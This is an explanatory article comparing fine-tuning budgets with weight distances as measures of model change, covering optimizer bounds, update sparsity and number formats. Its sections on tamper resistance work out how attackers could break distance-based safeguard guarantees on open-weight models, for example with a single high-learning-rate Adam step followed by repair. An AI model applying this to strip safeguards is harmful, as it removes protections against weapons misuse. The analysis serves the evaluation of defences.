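# Measuring a change to an AI model by fine-tuning budget or by weight distance

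## What do a fine-tuning budget and a weight distance each measure?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on far less data than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing requests for help with weapons. The developer has no control over either if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its weights.

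People who work with altered models often have to state how large the change was, and they can use either a fine-tuning budget or a weight distance. A fine-tuning budget measures how much effort went into the change. A weight distance measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. Longer training tends to go with a larger weight distance, but using one measure as a substitute for the other can be badly misleading.

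### The fine-tuning budget

Training proceeds in steps, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass the network makes predictions for a batch, a small set of examples, and the software computes the loss, which is a number for how wrong those predictions were. The backward pass then determines for every weight whether to raise or lower it in order to reduce the loss, and adjusts it. The learning rate is a multiplier on that adjustment. In the simplest version of the procedure,

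new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. One batch and the one update that follows from it make a training step.

A budget can come in several units. Some people count steps, others examples or epochs (an epoch is one full pass through the fine-tuning data), others tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Converting between them is simple arithmetic: tokens per step times the number of steps gives total tokens, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) spells out. The unit that allows comparison across models of different sizes is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense language model, one that uses all its weights on every token, the standard estimate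 is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

with $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The estimate goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The 6 has a plain origin, which *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out: each weight costs about 2 operations per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass costs twice as much again. The formula leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the text in view, which is small for large models reading texts of ordinary length.

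Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, makes a good example. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models, known as mixtures of experts, route each token through only part of the network, and then $N$ counts only the active part. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion enter the formula.)

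Suppose someone fine-tunes Qwen3-8B for three epochs on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same rule to fine-tuning, multiplying $6N$ by the number of epochs, the number of examples and their average length in tokens. The run processes 1.5 million tokens and uses 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about one 24-millionth of the compute used for the original training. With eight examples per batch, it takes 375 steps.

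This calculation does not include the learning rate. With a learning rate of zero, the run would still take 375 steps and 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the weights would not change. A budget is therefore incomplete without a learning rate. A step count is also incomplete without a batch size, since 375 steps with 64 examples each would process eight times as much data as 375 steps with 8 examples each.

Compute can also include work that doesn't directly update the model's weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at a task, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* includes in its compute total the operations used to generate those attempts and to run a fixed reference model over them.

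### The weight distance

A weight distance is computed by subtracting each old weight from the corresponding new one and reducing the differences to a single size with a rule called a norm. The usual choice is the Euclidean, or L2, norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

$$\lVert w' - w \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^2}$$

The weight distance depends on how large the model's original weights were, so researchers often divide it by the norm of those weights to get the relative weight distance. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, calculates this ratio for each block of weights and treats a small value as a sign that fine-tuning left the block close to its original weights.

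For example, a model with the four weights (4, 2, −2, 1) has a weight norm of √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. If fine-tuning changes the weights to (4.3, 2, −2.4, 1), the differences are (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the relative weight distance is 0.5 / 5, or 10%.

Two other measures of the same change are common. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest single difference, here 0.4. The L0 count is the number of weights that changed at all, here 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every difference leaves it where it was.) The three can disagree completely about which change is bigger:

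| Differences from the original | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

The changes are equal by L2, but the second is the largest by L∞ and the smallest by L0. *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) uses another measure, the average absolute change per weight, because a count of modified weights doesn't reflect how much each one changed.

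The disagreement also appears at full scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning, and treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. An L0 count therefore makes supervised fine-tuning look like a nearly complete rewrite of the model.

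Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight in a model while moving the weights only a modest distance overall, so a reported weight distance should specify whether it counts the weights that changed or measures how far they moved. In the fine-tuning runs behind *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), at most about one weight in 100,000 kept its old value. The same paper looked at seven published pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found a cosine of at least 0.99 between the two sets of weights. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. If both lists also have the same norm, 0.99 corresponds to a relative weight distance of about 14%, so these pairs are at most about that far apart. For some specialist models, which were trained on far more data, the cosine was only 0.20 to 0.60, which on the same assumption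 is a distance of 0.9 to 1.3 times the original norm.

### Process and endpoint

A fine-tuning budget describes the process that produced a model, while a weight distance compares two finished models and doesn't show how one was turned into the other.

In this example, the four-weight model again starts from (4, 2, −2, 1), the batch size and learning rate stay fixed, and the gradients happen to move exactly one weight by 0.1 at each step. Path length is the sum of the sizes of all the updates.

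| Run | Steps | What the steps do | Final weights | Path length | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | raise the first weight each time | (4.4, 2, −2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Spread | 4 | raise each weight once | (4.1, 2.1, −1.9, 1.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Back and forth | 4 | raise the first weight, lower it, raise it, lower it | (4, 2, −2, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Long | 8 | raise the first weight six times, lower it twice | (4.4, 2, −2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

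The runs with four steps have identical budgets and end at distances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The long run costs twice as much as the straight one and finishes on exactly the same weights. Someone who holds only the two files, original and final, cannot tell four steps from eight, or either from a person who opened the file and typed in 4.4. Path length can never be smaller than the distance, but it can be much larger, and the distance gives no hint of by how much. (How far a budget can move the weights at most is a question with a mathematical answer, and it depends heavily on the learning rate.)

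Training steps do undo each other in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the weights of a language model through a run of PRIME, an RL algorithm. Training consistently updated about 20% of the weights and never updated about 72%. The remaining 8% received updates that cancelled out, so comparing the weights before and after training would not show those updates.

The same researchers also produced nearly identical models by two procedures. They fine-tuned a model in the normal way and noted which weights had changed. Then they repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of updates, but trained only those weights and froze the rest. For PRIME, 90.5% of the weights in the two finished models agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001.

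Equal budgets with unequal distances are easier to find. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) tracked the L2 distance epoch by epoch while fine-tuning networks pretrained on different datasets. The weights moved less when the pretraining data resembled the new data. Counting epochs could not have revealed this difference. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that a network has less to adjust when it already has most of the features it needs.

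### Who needs such a number

Testers of safeguards mostly measure attacks by fine-tuning budget, usually the number of steps. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or internal activations that can undermine its safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering, and a claim of resistance means little unless the tester states how strong the tampering was. *TAMPERBENCH* cites a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. This gap is a reason to ask what differed between the attacks besides the number of steps.

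A regulator has to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model and offers the result under its own name becomes legally responsible for a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place that point at a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such changes are hard to measure, the guidelines offer a budget as an indicative criterion, which is met when the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. The 375-step run above used far less than that, so it would not count as a new model by this criterion.

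Weight distance has shown some promise for predicting whether a change will last. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular data or knowledge, and a relearning attack is fine-tuning that brings the lost material back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied both in small image classifiers and found that the L2 distance between the original and the unlearned model helped to predict which models would resist relearning. The fine-tuning budget could not have predicted this in their experiments, because they gave every unlearning method the same 100 epochs. The unlearned models still ended up at such different distances from the original that the paper plots them on a logarithmic axis.

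Neither number measures the behaviour that all these people ultimately care about, such as whether the model now helps with a weapon, whether it has become a more dangerous product, or whether it still recognises the images it was supposed to forget. Suppose the four-weight model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. For the inputs (0, 1, 0, 10), the original weights give 2 + 10 = 12. Raising the first weight by 0.5 leaves the output at 12, but raising the fourth weight by 0.5 instead makes it 17. The two changes have the same L2 distance, the same largest change and the same number of changed weights, and five steps of 0.1 would be enough for either, so the only way to tell them apart is to run the model.

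The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute, the measure it uses, is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Siddiqui and colleagues measured behaviour separately, as accuracy on the images that the model was meant to forget. Hossain and colleagues also rate the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. They test its general knowledge and reasoning too, because an attack can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but is of no practical use.

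## How far can a given budget move the weights?

Each of the four-step runs above could end at most 0.4 from the original weights, because each update had size 0.1. Every fine-tuning run has a similar limit, which depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). Most runs probably end far below their limit, and how far below depends on whether the updates move the weights in the same direction.

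### The ceiling

Write $\Delta_t$ for the update at step $t$. The total change after $T$ steps is the sum of the updates, so

$$\lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t \Big\rVert \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \Delta_t \rVert .$$

The right-hand side is the path length, and the two sides are equal only if all the updates point in the same direction. Using this to bound how far a given budget can move the weights requires a limit on the size of each update.

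In plain gradient descent, an update is the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the gradient $g_t$, so its size is $\eta_t \lVert g_t \rVert$. The learning rate alone doesn't limit this, since a gradient can be arbitrarily large. Many training runs therefore clip the gradient: if its norm exceeds a chosen value $c$, the software scales it down until the norm is $c$. No update can then be larger than $\eta_t c$, which gives

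$$\lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert_2 \le c \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t .$$

With $c = 1$, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the ceiling is 0.2. This is the L2 distance for the whole model, however many weights it has. (Momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each update, can raise the ceiling tenfold at the common setting of 0.9.)

Developers of language models mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, and the ceiling there is very different. For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares:

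$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2 .$$

Both averages start at zero, so Adam rescales them to correct for the low start, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is

$$\Delta_t = -\eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is always 3 has an average of 3 and a root mean square of 3, so it moves by one learning rate per step. A weight whose gradient is always 0.003 also moves by one learning rate per step. If the gradient alternates between +3 and −3, the average is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. Multiplying all the gradients by the same factor changes nothing, so a clipping norm doesn't set the ceiling here.

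Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave an explicit bound for one weight and one step, neglecting $\epsilon$:

$$|\Delta_t| \le \begin{cases} \eta \, (1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2} & \text{if } 1-\beta_1 > \sqrt{1-\beta_2}, \\ \eta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kingma and Ba's default settings for Adam are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which limit a weight's movement in one step to 0.1/0.0316, or 3.16, times the learning rate. They wrote that a step this large occurs only when the weight's gradient has been zero at every step except the current one. Otherwise they expected steps of roughly one learning rate at most.

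This bound is too low. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) derived a maximum update of 7.27 learning rates for the default settings, and of 1.16 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which many developers of large language models use. Suppose a weight's gradient is almost zero for a very long time and then stays at 1. After 12 steps at 1, $m$ has reached 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, but $v$ responds more slowly and has only reached 1 − 0.999¹² = 0.012. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the update is about 6.6 learning rates. The ratio of $m$ to $\sqrt{v}$ then falls back towards 1, and over 10,000 steps the larger updates add only about 12% to the distance the weight travels.

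Miahi and Belilovsky didn't measure the ratio, but they argue that it rarely exceeds 2 in real training, partly because about 99% of the weights in their runs had a nonzero gradient at every step. One learning rate per step is therefore a good working estimate for Adam, but a proof has to use the higher figure.

When gradients are sparse, Adam also keeps moving a weight after its gradient has returned to zero, because $m$ takes many steps to fade. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves that these leftover updates stay bounded, but they can still add up. With the default settings, a single nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros moves the weight by 3.16 learning rates on the first step, 2.85 on the second, 2.56 on the third, and about 32 in total over all steps. This could matter for weights used only for rare words, which get a zero gradient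 from most batches.

If each weight moves by at most $\eta_t$ per step, no weight can move further than the sum of the learning rates. For $N$ weights, the ceiling on the L2 distance is then

$$\lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t .$$

The factor $\sqrt N$ is about 83,000 for a model with 6.9 billion weights. With the same learning rate and 10,000 steps as in the clipped gradient descent example, Adam's ceiling is about 16,600 instead of 0.2. If a report gives the number of steps and the learning rate but not the optimizer, readers can therefore tell very little about how far the weights could have moved.

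### How updates add up

Squaring the distance makes it clear what separates a run that reaches its ceiling from one that doesn't:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_t \Delta_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2 + 2 \sum_{s<t} \Delta_s \cdot \Delta_t .$$

The last term is positive if the updates tend to agree, and negative if they tend to undo each other. For $T$ updates of equal size $\delta$, with an average cosine of $\rho$ between pairs of updates, the formula becomes

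$$\text{distance} = \delta \sqrt{T + T(T-1)\rho} .$$

If all the updates point in the same direction, $\rho$ is 1 and the distance is $\delta T$, so it grows linearly with the number of steps. This is roughly what happens while the loss slopes steadily in one direction. If the updates are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and the distance is $\delta \sqrt T$. This is a random walk, which is a reasonable model when the gradient depends mostly on which examples are in the batch.

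Over a long run, even slight agreement between the directions of updates can move the weights much farther than a random walk would. With 10,000 updates, an average cosine of 0.01 gives a distance of about $1{,}005\,\delta$, ten times the $100\,\delta$ expected from a random walk. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the average update in their image classifiers was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random scatter around it. If the average is a hundredth of the scatter, the cosine is about 1/10,000, and after 10,000 steps the agreement contributes as much to the squared distance as the noise does.

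Hoffer and colleagues found that in the early phase of training, while the learning rate was high, the distance from the starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, which fits neither of the two laws above.

| Growth law | When it applies | Distance after $T$ steps | Effect of going from 100 to 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Updates all agree | $\delta T$ | 100 times as far |
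| Square root | Updates are unrelated | $\delta \sqrt T$ | 10 times as far |
| Logarithmic | Early phase of Hoffer and colleagues' runs | proportional to $\log T$ | twice as far |

Their explanation treats the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a particle that noise pushes around in it. On flat ground the particle performs an ordinary random walk. On rugged ground it has to cross barriers, and in their model the height of these barriers grows in proportion to the distance $d$ that the particle has to cover. The time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. Reaching distance $d$ therefore takes about $e^d$ steps, so after $T$ steps the particle has moved a distance of about $\log T$. To test the assumption about the landscape, they moved a random distance in a random direction 1,000 times, each time starting from a network's initial weights. The distances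 went up to about 10, the greatest distance in their training runs. The spread of the loss grew in proportion to the distance, as the model requires.

The conditions were far from those of fine-tuning a language model. Most of the results come from ResNet-44, a small image classifier that Hoffer and colleagues trained from random weights using gradient descent with momentum. The logarithmic curve describes only the phase before they lowered the learning rate. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, starts from trained weights and usually uses Adam.

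Hoffer and colleagues also describe a rival explanation. Two of them later showed, with a co-author, that the weights grow logarithmically even in logistic regression, a very simple classifier, if a straight boundary can separate the classes. This growth involves no barriers. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident and its gradient shrinks exponentially, roughly as $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, whose solution is $w = \log t$ plus a term that soon becomes negligible. The updates all point the same way but get smaller. Adam would mostly cancel this shrinkage, because it divides each gradient by the recent size of the gradients. If this explains the curve, there is little reason to expect the same curve under Adam.

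The distance can also depend on the amount of data. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) trained small networks with four hidden layers on images, using gradient descent on small batches, until they reached a set level of fit. The distance from the initial weights grew as the number of training examples to the power of 0.25 to 0.4, so ten times the data meant 1.8 to 2.5 times the distance. Networks that had to memorise random labels moved further. Making the layers wider left the distance about the same or reduced it, so the $\sqrt N$ in Adam's ceiling does not mean that larger models move further in general.

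### An example with 6.9 billion weights

This example uses a model with 6.9 billion weights, fine-tuned for 10,000 Adam steps at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The settings come from an attack on Deep Ignorance, a family of open-weight models built to resist tampering. The numbers below are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the weights have a root mean square of 0.02, which gives a norm of 83,000 × 0.02, or about 1,660.

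| Updates | Movement per weight | L2 distance | Relative weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | at most 0.2 | about 16,600 | 10 (1,000%) |
| Unrelated | about 0.002 | about 166 | 0.1 (10%) |

The upper row multiplies the learning rate by 10,000 steps, and the lower row multiplies it by the square root of 10,000, or 100. Adam's averaging spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps but doesn't change its total contribution, so the square-root law still holds. The same budget could therefore move the weights by a tenth of their original norm or, in theory, by ten times that norm.

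The assumed weight size is realistic. Miahi and Belilovsky measured five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found mean absolute sizes between 0.012 and 0.022. The root mean square is always at least as large as this mean. A smaller assumed size would raise the relative distances but not change the absolute ones.

Many training runs lower the learning rate as they go. If it falls linearly to zero, the ceiling halves and the random-walk estimate drops by about 42%. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times a decay coefficient times the weight. With a coefficient of 0.1, this shrinks the weights by about 2% over the whole run, which is trivial compared with the ceiling but noticeable compared with a random walk of 10%.

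The distances inferred for published models in the previous section are much closer to the lower row. They are at most about 14% for the instruction-tuned models and around 100% even for the specialist ones. Those models had their own budgets, so their distances don't test this calculation, but they suggest that the ceiling is a poor estimate of how far a run will move the weights.

Doubling the batch size doubles the compute but leaves the ceiling at 0.2 per weight, because neither the number of steps nor the learning rate changes. With 4,000 tokens per step, the run uses 40 million tokens and, by the $6ND$ rule, about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With 8,000 tokens per step, it uses about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The actual distance may well change, since a larger batch averages out some of the noise and so makes successive updates more similar.

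The same compute can therefore also allow very different ceilings. At a fixed learning rate, halving the batch size allows twice as many steps for the same compute, which doubles the ceiling. Hoffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in measured distances when they trained with different batch sizes for the same number of epochs. The runs with small batches made more updates and ended further from their starting point. The rate of growth also differed somewhat between batch sizes, and was highest at 128 examples per batch. In practice, people often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which also changes the ceiling. Hoffer and colleagues recommended raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, while others raise it in direct proportion to the batch size.

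### Same recipe, different seeds

Despite the wide gap between the two rows of the table, a budget can predict a distance very precisely if everything else about the run stays the same. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) fine-tuned 50 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. In each layer, all 50 ended at almost exactly the same L2 distance from the original weights.

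The 50 models ended at different weights. Jang and colleagues averaged them to get a centre and found that individual models were 13.133 from it, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The average of two models was 9.192 from the centre, the average of three was 7.439, and the average of five was 5.633.

Independent noise would produce just this pattern. Suppose that every run adds the same shared change to the original weights and then a random displacement of its own. The average of $k$ out of 50 models should then have a distance from the centre proportional to $\sqrt{1/k - 1/50}$. Starting from 13.133 for a single model, this predicts 9.19, 7.43 and 5.63. So the seed decides the direction of the random part but has almost no influence on its length. (The distance from the original weights must be greater than 13.133, because it also includes the shared change, which is at right angles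 to the random part.)

The likely reason is the number of weights. The squared length of a random displacement is a sum over all the weights in a layer, and when there are very many of them, unusually large and small terms average out almost completely. Jang and colleagues propose that fine-tuned weights follow a Gaussian distribution within each layer, which would have this effect. Consistent with this, they found that the angles between models varied much more for single rows of a weight matrix, which contain far fewer weights.

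The researchers found the same regularity with other optimizers, datasets, forms of data augmentation and network designs, and at every epoch during training. But each comparison was between runs that used the same recipe. They also tested only image models and lacked the resources to test the largest ones. For a language model, it makes sense to run the recipe once or twice and measure the distance. If the regularity holds, further runs with new seeds should end at nearly the same distance, but changing the learning rate, optimizer or dataset would require a new measurement.

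### Turning a distance back into steps

The ceiling can also be useful in reverse. Suppose that the developer of a safeguard could prove that it holds as long as no weight moves by more than 0.001. If an attacker's Adam run moves each weight by at most one learning rate per step, leaving the guaranteed region takes more than

$$T = \frac{0.001}{\eta}$$

steps. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ that is 50 steps. At 10⁻³, the default in the original Adam paper, a single step reaches the edge. A guaranteed distance therefore amounts to a guaranteed number of steps only if something limits the attacker's learning rate. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can set such a limit. Nobody can set one for a model that people have downloaded.

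Even the figure of 50 steps is slightly generous. If every step moved a weight by Miahi and Belilovsky's maximum of 7.27 learning rates, 7 steps would be enough, although actual runs would hardly ever come near this worst case.

A random walk also helps the defender less than the drift of a typical weight suggests. If each update moves a weight up or down by 2 × 10⁻⁵ with equal probability, a typical weight takes about 2,500 steps to drift by 0.001. But the guarantee lapses as soon as any weight moves farther than that, and among 6.9 billion weights, the first would do so after about 70 steps. A guarantee on L2 distance doesn't lapse because one weight drifts past 0.001, but the first step of an Adam run can exceed it. On that step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate. In this model, at a learning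 rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, that is an L2 distance of about 1.7, which is already outside a guaranteed radius of 1.

High learning rates can ruin a model, which might stop attackers from using them. In Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ destabilised training, and the rate in the example is well above that. But RL is unusually sensitive, and they note that supervised fine-tuning generally uses higher rates. They also put the rates for original training at 100 to 1,000 times those of RL fine-tuning, which implies about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Rates of this size are therefore not destructive in themselves, although a finished model has more capabilities to damage than one training from random weights.

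An attacker also doesn't have to keep the learning rate high. One Adam step at 10⁻³ moves each weight by 0.001, which is 5% of the assumed typical size, and the instruction-tuned models above may have moved further than that without breaking. A single step is cruder than a long run because it follows the gradient of just one batch, and it might do serious damage. The attacker could then try to repair the model by continuing at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the guarantee would no longer cover those steps.

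Testers have to check whether this works on the model in question. The effects of high learning rates can be hard to predict even in tiny networks. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained a network with 83 weights to classify iris flowers and found signs of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate. Testers can discard attacks that reduce the model's general ability too much, as *TAMPERBENCH* does, but this only removes failed attacks and doesn't limit the learning rate of the rest.

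A guarantee of this kind is also hard to prove. Certified unlearning, the best-known type of proof about removed data, guarantees that the unlearned model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. It usually doesn't involve a radius around the finished model. If two models are almost indistinguishable, they remain so after the same procedure is applied to both. Fine-tuning on unrelated data therefore can't recover much more from the unlearned model than from the retrained one, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. But either model can learn the material again from fresh examples, so the guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker who has some. The proofs also tend to need assumptions that large neural networks don't meet, such as a loss with a single valley.

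A certificate in terms of distance would have to cover every possible change within the radius, including changes that nobody made by training. One way to obtain it is to add noise. Suppose that a model adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its weights whenever it answers. If two such models have weights at an L2 distance of $d$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their noisy weights, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is

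$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Nagarajan uses this formula for a different purpose, to bound a network's error on new data. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, the formula implies that the probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two models by at most $d/2\sigma$.

For the model with 6.9 billion weights, adding noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.002, a tenth of the typical weight, guarantees that harmful answers become at most 10 percentage points more likely up to an L2 distance of 0.0004. Gradient descent with a clipping norm of 1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ needs at least 20 steps to move the weights that far. The first step of Adam at the same learning rate moves them about 4,000 times that distance. Even noise as large as the weights would extend the radius only to 0.004. The guarantee also applies only to a model that adds the noise, and anyone who has downloaded the weights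 can leave it out.

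## When does a lot of training move the weights only a little?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best-studied case of long training that leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a costly process that seems to need surprisingly small changes to the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the weights in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

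Later studies confirmed that RL changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning does. Researchers disagree about why, but part of the explanation is how computers store numbers.

### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as the share of a model's $n$ weights that stay the same:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert w' - w \rVert_0}{n}$$

The L0 norm counts the weights that fine-tuning changes. Update sparsity is the share it leaves unchanged, so changing two weights out of four gives a sparsity of 50%. The paper reports this measure for published models from seven training algorithms. With PPO, GRPO and PRIME, the model generates new answers throughout training and learns from their scores, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO use a fixed collection of better and worse answers. In the main results, sparsity ranged from 68.5% for a GRPO model for mathematics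 to 96% for a KTO model. Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights, so RL had not just skipped some layers.

Zhu and colleagues point out that under the tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. They used a relative tolerance of 0.1% instead. All these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which that tolerance amounts to requiring identical values. By this test, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after RL, and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

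Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the old tolerance to two of the same models, and the appendix of Mukherjee and colleagues repeats their count with a tolerance of 0.00000001. This makes it possible to see how much the tolerance matters:

| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
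| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The stricter test raises the share of changed weights from 4% to 28% for the KTO model but barely changes it for the last model. The same appendix lists an ORPO model with only 53% of its weights unchanged even at the looser tolerance, well below the range in the main results. The gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning remains under the stricter test, but a sparsity figure is hard to interpret unless the tolerance is given.

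### The spacing of stored numbers

A bfloat16 number has only 7 binary digits after the leading one, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 to 0.031), the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. A weight near 0.02, the typical size assumed in the previous section, has to move by half that gap, about 0.000061, before it rounds to a different value.

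Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in their RL runs. A full-size Adam update at that rate moves a weight by 0.000001, which is lost when the weight is rounded to bfloat16. Training software usually adds up the updates in a more precise copy of the weights, kept in the 32-bit format float32, and rounds this copy to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model. About 61 full-size updates in the same direction are then enough to change the bfloat16 weight. At the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO and PRIME runs, it takes about 122. If the updates go up and down at random, a typical weight needs about 61², or 3,700, steps at the higher rate to drift by half the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values.

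Without the float32 copy, rounding erases each update of this size before the next one arrives, so the weight never changes, however long training runs. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

A random walk gives a rough idea of how far the weights would move over a whole run with a float32 copy. The figures below are calculated, not measured. They assume that every weight starts at a stored value near 0.02 and that each step randomly moves it up or down by one learning rate.

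| Learning rate | Steps | Typical drift | Stored weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 0.00002 | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | 0.00009 | 50% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 0.0004 | 12% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8,000 | 0.0018 | 3% |

The upper rows use a learning rate typical of RL, and the lower rows use the one from the previous section's fine-tuning example. Changing only the learning rate produces a contrast much like the one between RL and supervised fine-tuning. Real weights vary in size, and smaller ones change more easily because the values they can take are closer together, so the calculation can't predict the figure for any particular model.

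An "unchanged" weight therefore has the same value in the stored file before and after training, but training may still have updated it. The description is accurate for anyone who runs the model in bfloat16, because the computation uses the rounded values. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that PRIME never updated about 72% of the weights, but they were comparing 21 saved versions of the model, and an update too small to survive rounding would not have appeared in any of them. Miahi and Belilovsky found nonzero gradients for about 99% of the weights at every step, and they argue that rounding hides most of the resulting updates.

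In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the format directly by training a 30-billion-weight model with GRPO and counting how many weights changed from one step to the next.

| Number format | Weights that changed per step |
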